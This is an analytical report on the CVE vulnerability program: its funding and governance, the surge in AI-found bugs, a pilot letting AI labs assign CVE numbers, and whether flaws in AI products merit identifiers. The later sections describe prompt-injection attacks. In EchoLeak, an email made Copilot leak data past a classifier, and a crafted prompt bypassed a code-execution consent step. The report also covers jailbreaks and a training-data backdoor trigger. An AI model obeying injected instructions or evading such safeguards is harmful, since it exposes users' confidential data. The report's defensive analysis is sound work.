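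The House never voted on the amendment. According to runZero, the House Rules Committee cleared it for debate on 29 June 2026, but the next day the House rejected the rule governing debate on the whole bill. Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment, which kept it from a vote in July. Both accounts could be right if the committee left the amendment out of a second rule, although neither source says so. The Senate's version of the bill did not mention CVE, so the amendment could become law that year only if negotiators from the two chambers added it.

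### Plans for better records

CISA published *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework* in late September 2026. By then, CNAs had published more than 67,000 records that year, and one forecast put the 2026 total at 96,000, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA argued that AI tools were speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities and exposing weaknesses in how the program handles reports.

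The framework divides quality into four areas: governance, participation, technical infrastructure and the content of records. It sets no targets or deadlines, but it suggests measures for each area, such as how quickly the program makes decisions, how it handles conflicts of interest, how reliably its systems run and how often CNAs have to correct published records.

Experts liked the aims of CISA's improvement plan more than the plan itself. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on identifiers for commercial software, said he supported everything in the plan, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he said CISA had ignored the most important problem, which is that a growing share of new records have no machine-readable software identifier. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck noted that CISA could already measure much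 of what it proposed to measure but did not publish the results.

Condon's point matters for CISA's claim that it should lead CVE. If CISA wants others to trust it to run the program, it could start by publishing current figures, which would not require a new law or the agreement of foreign governments.

In August 2026, four months after it stopped trying to enrich every record in the NVD, NIST requested public comments on how to modernize the database. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. Looking beyond the NVD is sensible because NIST cannot easily fix a record whose supplier, product and version fields contain nothing useful, and CISA cannot make a record useful to a hospital if nobody adds a reliable severity score. The joint plan in the defense amendment would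 have required the two agencies to deal with these problems together.

### Four ways to run CVE

In *CVE at a Crossroads*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, proposes an international alternative to CISA's and the Foundation's models. A Global Vulnerability Catalog would replace CVE and keep all its existing numbers and records. The catalogue would only identify vulnerabilities and maintain their records. National or regional programs would use its numbers to provide other services, such as advice on which bugs to fix first.

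A fourth approach is to link several databases. ENISA favors a mild version, in which organizations in Europe, Japan and elsewhere oversee the CNAs in their regions but everyone still uses CVE numbers. GCVE goes further by letting participants assign their own numbers.

| Model | Funding | Foreign trust | Influence of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control | Mostly the US budget, perhaps with outside contributions | Weakest, though more foreign board members could help | Suppliers do not pay for the program, but they number their own bugs and hold many Board seats |
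| Non-profit foundation | Several governments, companies or other donors | Better, if no one country dominates | Large donors could gain influence |
| International catalogue | Governments, philanthropies and industry | Strongest, because other governments would share control | Government money and votes would balance industry's |
| Linked databases | Each region or organization pays for its own | Strong, because each can rely on its own system | No supplier could control them all, but suppliers might favor the most lenient |

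The best argument for government control is that someone has to answer for a public service. Congress can question CISA's director and, if it passes a law like the amendment, ask about any failure to do what the law requires. CISA is also right that companies have reasons to keep quiet about their bugs. But federal funding has not kept suppliers out of the program. Beardsley describes the present Board as "pretty heavy" with American software vendors, and most records already come from outside the government. Government control also exposes CVE to politics. In the months around the funding scare, CISA faced cuts from an administration whose allies accused the agency of helping to censor conservatives online.

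The Foundation can reply that relying on one sponsor caused the problem in April. With several donors, the program could survive the loss of any one of them, and a charity could present itself as neutral more easily than an American agency could. It could also publish its contracts. CISA's worry about donors is still reasonable, especially since the Foundation draws its leaders from the existing Board, and the mailing-list post names a Microsoft employee among them. Limiting the size of gifts and the number of suppliers' seats would reduce the risk but might make it harder to raise money. MITRE also holds the copyright in the CVE List, so the Foundation would need MITRE's cooperation or a new list.

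The Institute's proposal has the clearest division of labor. Governments could still disagree about which bugs are urgent while using the same number for each bug, which is roughly how the European database already works. The difficulty is political, because the United States would have to give up some control and other governments would have to pay for something they now receive free. Although the plan is meant to reduce dependence on the US government, the Institute wants the White House to start it by leading talks and Congress to guarantee funding in the meantime.

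Linked databases offer the best protection against a sudden shutdown, since a budget cut in one country would not stop the others. But they could also bring back the problem CVE was created to solve. If a European and an American database assign different numbers to the same bug, someone has to notice and link them, and until then a customer may count one bug as two. ENISA's version mostly avoids this by keeping CVE numbers, but that means it would still depend on the central system.

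ENISA's version is probably the easiest to achieve, because it builds on existing roles and doesn't require a new treaty, charity or law. It would spread the work and some of the authority, but it would not by itself give CVE a second source of money for its central systems. It would therefore work best alongside shared funding of the kind the Institute proposes.

### One sponsor and one contractor

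The April scare showed that one agency's delay over one contract could threaten a service used around the world. The Board learned of the danger a day in advance and had no way of its own to keep the service running. Hundreds of CNAs were in the same position. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) recalls that experts have since criticized the program as a single point of failure.

CVE had two such points, its sponsor and its operator. Another government might have offered money on 15 April, but it would have needed an agreement within hours with MITRE, which had the staff, the servers and the rights to the list. If MITRE had been unable to continue, CISA would have had the money but no operator ready to take over. Most of the proposals emphasize finding more sponsors, which would deal with only the first point.

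Barsoum's and Dikbiyik's predictions about the damage a stoppage would have done are plausible but untested, because the service never stopped. Suppliers might have managed for some weeks with numbers they had already reserved, or publication might have halted on the first day. The scare is also not evidence that American sponsorship has distorted any record, or that a charity, which can also run short of money, would have been more reliable.

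A longer notice period, a public end date for the contract and a rehearsed plan for another organization to take over would have made April 2025 much less alarming under any of the four models. As of March 2026, even the Board had not been allowed to see the contract, which contains the next renewal date.

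## AI companies as CVE reporters: the 2026 pilot

CVE's funding looked safer by the spring of 2026, but AI models were now finding bugs in software faster than people could check, number and fix them. The CVE Program responded with a pilot that would let the companies behind the most advanced models assign CVE numbers to the bugs their models find.

### More records than anyone forecast

CNAs published 48,171 CVE records in 2025. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 50,000 for 2026. By April Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The total had passed 67,000 by mid-September, and O'Flaherty reports a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. CNAs published about 174 records a day up to mid-April, and must have averaged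 more than 300 a day over the next five months to reach 67,000.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. About 40 organizations could use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find and fix bugs in important software before attackers find them. OpenAI launched a cybersecurity model a few days later. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at records from selected organizations and found more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June as in any month before Anthropic's announcement.

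The timing doesn't prove that the new models caused the whole increase. In April, the count was already 28% above the previous year's, and the number of CNAs was growing. But neither trend was nearly steep enough to explain the jump in June.

### From findings to fixes

Anthropic publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026.

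| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE numbers and GitHub advisories assigned | 733 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings they received, or about 12%. Most of the 37,966 candidates had never been reported to them, so it would be unfair to judge maintainers by the share of all candidates patched.

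The outside firms rejected only 6% of the findings they reviewed, which is a good result for the models, but only 1,862 reports came through that review. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. Unless the two groups overlap, more than 4,000 confirmed vulnerabilities had not yet been reported. Holding them back may be considerate, since a volunteer maintainer can't deal with 200 reports at once, but it also leaves users exposed to bugs that someone else's model could find.

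By May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), an article that appears to be AI-written and confuses some other details. If that figure is right, the share patched had doubled by November, but the number of unpatched reported bugs had still grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of this is ordinary delay, because a patch takes time and a CVE record usually comes later still.

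The US government has a separate program, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to vulnerabilities that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government's promises about the program were overblown, but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

### A forum for the people doing the work

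On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program held a four-hour online forum on AI-enabled discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, according to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026).

Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security and Bob Lord polled the audience live. Participants gave their location and role, then rated AI's effect on their work and described changes they had seen. Jacobs and Lord repeatedly asked them to answer from direct experience rather than what they had read on social media. Of those who answered, 49% received or validated vulnerability reports, and 44% assigned or published CVE numbers.

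Most participants reported more work, and some were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. The people who sort reports and coordinate CVE numbers seemed most affected. Researchers were generally more positive about automation, while open-source maintainers tended to say automation had saved them little manual effort. Organizations that use CVE data to protect their own systems wanted better tools and more help deciding what to fix first.

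Participants disagreed about the quality of AI-assisted reports. Several said obvious nonsense was becoming rarer, but reports could now be long, polished and wrong, and so took longer to dismiss. Others had seen better evidence and clearer writing. Many used AI to draft CVE records or reproduce bugs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though a person still reviewed them.

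The poll is better evidence of what problems people have than of how common each problem is. A supplier with a huge backlog has more reason to attend a forum about AI than one without, and people who process reports for a living made up much of the audience. The organizers say only that "hundreds" took part. They called the poll a beta test, and members of the CVE Board later supported a follow-up survey that would include people who had not attended.

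### Whether a rising count is a crisis

Gamblin, who had moved to Empirical Security, gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" at the forum. He argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list largely means that more organizations are finding and documenting them. Only a small fraction need urgent action. He thought words like "tsunami" push executives and security teams into unproductive responses. He would rather measure how many vulnerabilities attackers exploit and how well organizations fix them.

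Other speakers partly supported him. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, found signs that CNAs had recently been publishing more, but cautioned against relying on anecdotes. Findings must still pass human review before they become CVE records, so the number of records does not rise as fast as the number of discoveries.

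Gamblin is right that the CVE count is a poor measure of danger, since a bug does not become more dangerous when it gets a CVE ID. But most of the complaints at the forum were about the work of reviewing reports. Maintainers have to read a report before they can know that it is harmless, and a serious one may be waiting in the meantime.

One CNA grouped several vulnerabilities into a single CVE record, citing rising volumes and efficiency. On 5 August, members of the CVE Board worried that this would disrupt security tools that rely on each vulnerability having its own number. They wanted to reinforce the program's rule of one record per vulnerability and, in the meantime, add explanatory notes to the grouped records. If other CNAs did the same, the annual total of CVE records, which Gamblin already considers a poor measure, would become a worse one.

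### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

On the day of the forum, the security company JFrog showed how easily false reports could get into the CVE List. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) covered 55 advisories from a single GitHub account. JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and that the other described a real bug with unverified details.

Many of the advisories concerned SQLite, a small database program built into phones, browsers and much other software. Berger obtained the versions of SQLite that the advisories named, built them in isolated containers, and ran the supplied attacks with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, well after the version in question. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. A third listed a new release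 as the fix, but the relevant file had not changed in that release.

The evidence that these reports were false is stronger than the evidence that AI wrote them. Berger relied on GPTZero, an AI-text detector, to attribute them to AI. Such tools make mistakes, though the reports' references to nonexistent code are a common error of language models. Berger also describes the tests for only six of the SQLite reports, so readers must largely trust the total of 54.

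Anyone can request a CVE number and suggest a severity score through MITRE's public form, with no real identity check. The GitHub advisories supplied the public link that every CVE record needs. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then listed several of the bugs as critical, as did CISA's data program. Red Hat, which distributes SQLite with its operating system, gave one bug the maximum score of 10.0 and cut it to 7.6 a day later. According to Berger, nobody at any of these stages has to reproduce a bug or see a working attack. Agreement between ratings is a weak safeguard when they are based on the same advisory.

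The false records made work for other people. On Red Hat's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, someone checked the SQLite code behind two of them, found no error and could not reproduce the supposed bug. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). The correction was fairly quick, as some of the records had been public for only a few days, but outsiders had done the testing.

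A simple automatic check might have caught several of the fakes earlier. At the forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool his team is developing to check whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a person reviews it.

### What the pilot requires

CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program. An official at ENISA mentioned Anthropic as a possible CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms on which such companies could join as researchers and assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in products they do not make. They would have to follow both the ordinary CNA rules and the pilot's.

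The first requirement is that a person confirms each finding and the company provides evidence that lets others reproduce it. The fake SQLite findings would have failed this requirement. The record must also give the type of weakness, link the product to a code repository or download, and state the affected versions in a form customers can use. The company should check the severity score where practical.

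Next, the AI company has to check who can assign the bug a number. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company cannot assign one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company has to work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. Otherwise, it contacts the supplier and explains that the supplier can get a number from any CNA. If no other CNA has assigned a number and published a record within 72 hours, the AI company can do so. It also has to check for duplicates and consult its Root when the scope is unclear or disputed.

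The 72-hour rule is best read as governing who assigns the CVE number, while the bug itself can stay private for longer. Other parts of the pilot support this reading. Participants need a documented process for coordinated disclosure of medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities (presumably critical ones too), must notify suppliers before going public, and should avoid exposing users to bugs that have no fix. Read on its own, however, the rule would let a company publish a bug three days after telling a volunteer maintainer about it, when 45 to 90 days is common. A maintainer who receives a 72-hour notice may well read it that way, so the CVE Program should say outright that the bug can stay private for longer.

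The company should also propose a fix or workaround when it can, unless the maintainer has said they don't want suggestions. It has to answer reasonable questions about alternatives. Maintainers at the forum had asked for this kind of help. But Ken Williams of Broadcom warned there that AI can identify a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak fix, so someone who knows the software has to review the patch too.

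Participants should also use AI to judge whether anyone is likely to run the software in a way that exposes the bug. The CVE Program suggests prompts for this, including one for checking whether a vulnerable setup is "guaranteed or even likely". If an attack would work only on an unsupported or unrealistic installation, participants should not assign a CVE number. Ordinary CNAs lean towards assigning one when in doubt. The program evidently worries more about too many records from AI companies than too few. However, if a company publicizes a vulnerability that meets the program's criteria, it should assign a number even if the vulnerability is minor.

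The program also recommends that the companies prioritize critical or widely used software, suppliers that don't respond to reports, and products with no CNA of their own. This is a good use of the companies' abilities, since other researchers have the least reason or opportunity to examine these products.

After six months, the CVE Program will review the pilot's results, risks, workload and value to users of CVE data. It may then continue, change, expand, extend or end the pilot. The program has set no targets, so it is unclear what result would count as a failure.

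None of these requirements for AI companies, including reproducing a bug and having a person confirm it, applies to MITRE's public form, so an anonymous GitHub user can still submit an invented bug there. The pilot could help indirectly if it reduces the workload of MITRE's last-resort team, leaving more time to check everyone else's requests.

### Whose software it covers

The CVE Program says the pilot should focus AI-enabled research on "frontier labs' products and applications" that have meaningful adoption or significance. Taken literally, this means OpenAI's and Anthropic's own software, such as their chatbots and coding tools.

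That reading fits poorly with the rest of the document, because a company does not need to contact itself, wait 72 hours, or ask itself whether it would welcome a fix. The literal reading would also leave the pilot with almost nothing to do. OpenAI and Anthropic are CNAs for their own products, so they can already assign CVE IDs to those bugs, and the pilot's scope rule would stop any other participant from doing so. The phrase probably either puts the words "frontier labs'" in the wrong place, when they should describe the research, or refers to the AI tools that the companies use to find bugs. In both cases, the pilot covers vulnerabilities in other organizations' software.

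In the pilot, AI finds bugs in software, and how people should report flaws in the AI itself remains an open question. Suppose Anthropic's model discovers the missing permission check in the file-sharing program that exposed the payroll file. If the program's supplier is not a CNA, Anthropic could assign the bug a CVE ID under the pilot. But if a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes Anthropic's model give dangerous advice, the pilot gives her nowhere to report it. It also doesn't require Anthropic to check with other developers whether the same jailbreak works on their models.

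### Who has joined

The CVE Program's pilot document and the Board's August minutes don't list any participants. They also don't give a start date, so outsiders can't tell when the six-month pilot will end.

The pilot is separate from the CNA roles of Anthropic, OpenAI and AISLE. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software and services that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to Callahan. OpenAI (2025) describes a similar role for its own products in its November policy. CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities* reports that AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, joined under ENISA for its own products only. All three have the same kind of authority that Flock has over its cameras.

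AISLE has disclosed hundreds of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, Linux and other open-source software, in each case through the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) responsible for the project. AI companies therefore don't need the pilot to get CVE IDs for their findings. The pilot would mainly save time on products whose suppliers have no CNA.

CNAs and others had doubts about the pilot's purpose and terminology. On 19 August, the CVE Board decided to explain the pilot to the program's working groups and set up a small group to consider scope, duplicates and credit. Duplicates seem likely if several companies run similar models on the same popular code. The program would then have to decide which company found the bug first, and a company that has kept its findings private can't easily prove when it made them. Anthropic addresses this with its disclosure ledger, where it publishes digital fingerprints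 of findings it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later check the full details against the fingerprints.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI companies have also chosen to report some of the weaknesses they found to the government instead of CVE. In July 2026, they could still be fairly open about such work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

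The companies handled later discoveries very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

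Neither company named an affected algorithm. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had mentioned the discoveries on 2 December and found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, though readers can't check this without the technical details.

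The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to anonymous sources in a New York Times story relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had told the NSA and CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

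Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites reports that Anthropic stopped in October and the other two in November. Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention a pause in their joint statement, and they endorse the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

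As in coordinated disclosure, the finders reported the weakness privately and withheld the details. But no single supplier can patch a weakness in mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own replacement work to take until the first half of 2027. CVE records are public, so one would have been of little use while the weakness was being kept secret.

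Secrecy makes it harder for people to respond. A bank can begin replacing its encryption after a general warning, but it can't tell which systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their coins. Bitcoin's price fell by more than 20% after the disclosure, according to Wheatley.

The NSA is also an unusual coordinator because it both protects American systems and gathers intelligence, so it could benefit from weaknesses that others have not fixed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case, the agency publicly urged organizations to adopt stronger encryption, as a defender would. But Wheatley reports that the agency now wants to be the first to see any new code-breaking discovery made with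 AI, and Wheatley mentions no deadline by which it would have to warn the people whose systems are at risk.

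## Which flaws in AI products receive a CVE identifier

The cryptographic weaknesses stayed off the CVE List because the companies kept them secret. Most flaws in AI products are missing from the list because they don't meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability or because the developer chooses not to assign them an identifier. Some do receive one, and the best-known example is EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

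### An email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers office workers' questions using their company's emails and documents. It finds material that seems relevant to a question and passes it to a language model. Some of that material comes from strangers, since anyone can email an employee.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that instructions in a single email could make Copilot send out other information it was working with at the time, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses, including one that got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. The Aim Labs researchers argued that an email from an outsider should never be able to reach privileged data.

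Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The five months between report and publication exceeded the usual 45 to 90 days. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32711, called it "AI command injection" and rated it critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

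EchoLeak easily fits CVE's definition of a vulnerability because an outsider could read confidential data through a weakness in a named product. The definition applies whether or not the weakness involves a language model. Customers couldn't fix the flaw themselves, but the public CVE record gave them a reason to ask whether they had lost data before May.

### Two cases from 2026

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools includes a tool that lets an AI agent run code, normally after a person consents. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass the consent step and run code on the agent's computer. The flaw became public as CVE-2026-78379 on 25 August 2026, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which lists no known exploitation.

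The other case, CVE-2026-21852, is a flaw that could leak data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The security company Expel says users need version 2.0.65 or later. Expel was tracking 50 CVE numbers associated with Claude, but scanning tools covered only 44% of them. A customer whose scanner finds nothing could therefore still have a vulnerable version.

Both flaws were in software with version numbers, and customers could remove them by updating. CVE handles this kind of AI flaw about as well as it handles a bug in a file-sharing program.

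### A jailbreak, a biased system and a server fault

A customer might get a pharmacy's chatbot to tell them a drug dose by claiming to be a nurse. Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not assign an identifier to this jailbreak, because it has no security impact. The customer gains no extra access, and the chatbot stays available. Under another rule, CNAs should not assign identifiers to ways around "inherently imperfect" detection techniques, a category that includes most content filters.

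The argument against assigning CVE identifiers to jailbreaks is not conclusive, because CVE's definition of a vulnerability also covers behavior that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. Whether a developer's ban on dangerous advice counts as a security policy is disputed, and developers generally treat it as a safety policy. If the same technique made the chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions, the security impact would be clear and the flaw could qualify.

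Bias is easier to classify because the rule on security impact excludes it. No attacker gains anything and the system keeps running, even if the harm is serious. In one of MITRE's pilots, face matching worked better for some demographic groups than for others, which could deny people a service they are entitled to.

By contrast, an error in a hosted service that shows one customer another customer's conversations is a plain loss of confidentiality. CVE's rules forbid CNAs from refusing an identifier solely because the technology is cloud computing or AI, and they provide a label, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records about products that nobody can install. If such an error gets no identifier, the reason is probably the developer's policy rather than CVE's definition.

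### The working group and the current rules

The CVE Program adopted this technology-neutral approach in its 2024 rules. A presentation at that year's workshop for CNAs described the approach as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", according to notes from the CVE Program (2024). CNAs still needed to know which AI problems counted as vulnerabilities.

An AI working group had held a few informal meetings after a conference to discuss which flaws in AI products should receive a CVE identifier. In August 2024, members of the CVE Board (2024) pointed out that they were supposed to vote on new working groups, and asked for a charter. In December, a member warned the Board that outside organizations might define CVE's role in AI if the program did not do so soon.

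The working group then surveyed its members on which AI flaws should receive a CVE identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the January 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group was still working out how to use basic terms such as "model" and "system". If specialists who had volunteered for the subject disagreed, ordinary CNAs were unlikely to assign identifiers consistently.

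By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and bugs that let a model file run malicious code when a program loads it. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

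The CVE Program's rules are binding on CNAs, though a playbook can help interpret them. The version in force since August 2026 has no separate test for AI. Its most relevant change is to when evading a filter counts as a vulnerability. Under the 2024 version, getting past a detection system was not normally a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The new examples of exceptions are a detection technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in how the technique is implemented, so a developer's claims about a filter now matter less and its quality matters more.

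An agency chatbot might have a filter that blocks requests for personnel records. If a user gets past the filter by rewording a request, that alone should not get a CVE identifier. If a programming mistake means the filter never checks uploaded files, the mistake could get one. If the chatbot discloses records that the user has no right to see, the exposure is a security failure however the user got past the filter. EchoLeak is an example of this last case. The attackers had to evade Microsoft's classifier, but Microsoft assigned the identifier because Copilot disclosed information.

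The rules do not define "fundamentally ineffective". A researcher could argue that a filter qualifies if most determined attackers get past it, while the developer could call the same filter useful but imperfect. If the developer is a CNA, it makes the first decision.

This boundary could move. According to the rules, changes in technology and attitudes can create new kinds of vulnerability, such as sending data without encryption, which people once accepted. If a consensus develops around a problem that resembles a vulnerability, the CVE Program must consider updating its rules. Jailbreaks of agents that control bank accounts or machinery seem the most likely candidates for such a change, since their effects are harder to dismiss as unwanted text.

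### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

The chip maker NVIDIA goes further than the working group. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. A framework such as TensorFlow runs the model, and an application determines who can use it and what happens to its answers. NVIDIA holds that exploitable flaws are in this surrounding code, where engineers can also patch them.

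It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's form. The database works as designed when it runs them. The flaw is in the website, which should have checked the input first, so any CVE identifier belongs to the website.

NVIDIA then proposes two tests for assigning a CVE identifier to a model. The model must have failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that almost every proposed case fails both tests, because any model is open to the same families of attack if people can query it without restriction. An identifier would only repeat what is already known about models in general.

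| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the problem |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | The application, which allows too many queries or returns too much detail |
| Recovering private training data from a model's answers | The wider system, which needs privacy protections and monitoring |
| Disguised images, jailbreaks and other hostile inputs | The application, which fails to detect or limit them |
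| Malicious code that runs when someone loads a model | The framework or file format |
| Poisoned training data that plants a hidden behavior | Possibly the model itself |

NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoning because the attacker has changed the model. For example, an attacker might plant doctored examples in an image classifier's training data so that it mislabels any picture containing a small yellow square. Other models would not share this behavior, researchers could reproduce it, and users could learn from a CVE number which file to stop using. Even so, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better way to deal with poisoning.

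CVE's rules are compatible with this exception. A CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has altered it to make it malicious, but must not assign a CVE identifier to general-purpose malicious code. A popular free model with a planted backdoor could therefore qualify, while a model that criminals built for their own use presumably could not.

### The case for numbering models

Sidhpurwala, Mollett and three colleagues at Red Hat (2024) take a broader view of where vulnerabilities can be. In *Building Trust*, they agree with NVIDIA that a model is mostly data with some code, but write that it can contain an undiscovered security vulnerability from the start, much as ordinary software can. They count the difficulty of tracking model flaws among the field's main problems, along with the apparent lack of anyone clearly responsible for a model throughout its life.

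They also argue that security and safety often overlap. A prompt injection may expose personal information or make a model produce harmful content, depending on the prompt. They want separate but parallel processes for the two, with staff sharing what they learn. This supports tracking model flaws somewhere, though not necessarily in CVE.

Kian and Ferguson (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organization, took up the same problem at a 2025 conference on vulnerabilities. In their talk, *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, they tried to fit AI vulnerabilities into CVE, CWE and the usual severity scores, and introduced two newer disclosure frameworks. They asked whether the existing systems could adapt or whether AI needed new ones. The talk mainly compared frameworks and presented no new data, so it helps define the problem more than it settles it.

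Security companies have more practical complaints. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that attacks on AI target the data and algorithms behind a model's decisions, and that most conventional tools aren't equipped to recognize them. Zafran argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack shared identifiers. Both companies sell security products, but a concern similar to Zafran's led MITRE to create CVE.

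NVIDIA is right that problems shared by all models should not receive CVE identifiers, because a record saying that a particular model can be jailbroken would help nobody. NVIDIA's argument is weaker on three other points.

NVIDIA requires a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but leaves out the part of CVE's definition of a vulnerability that concerns security policies. Including that part would not make every jailbreak count as a vulnerability, but it would make some cases harder to dismiss.

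The comparison with SQL injection also overstates what application developers can do. A website can send commands and user input to a database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Cisco notes that AI systems generally do not separate instructions from data in this way. A developer can add filters and limit what an agent may do, but often can't stop the model from treating a stranger's text as instructions.

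CVE has a rule for products that depend on another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use the function, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, one identifier covers the shared problem. NVIDIA assumes that application developers can use models securely. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that only searches travel policy, but more doubtful for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send money. If nobody can build that agent securely on a given model, the rule seems to call for a single identifier for the model.

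NVIDIA's second test gives different results for downloadable and hosted models. Suppose version 3 of a free model recites phone numbers from its training data and version 3.1 does not. Thousands of users would learn from a CVE number which file to replace, so the flaw passes the test of usefulness even though memorization is common to many models. If the model is available only as a hosted service, users can't replace anything, and the benefit is much smaller.

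### What the CVE List contains so far

Most AI-related CVE records concern the software around models. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products rely on. The other third, about 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on the AI itself, and disclosures of these had increased since 2024.

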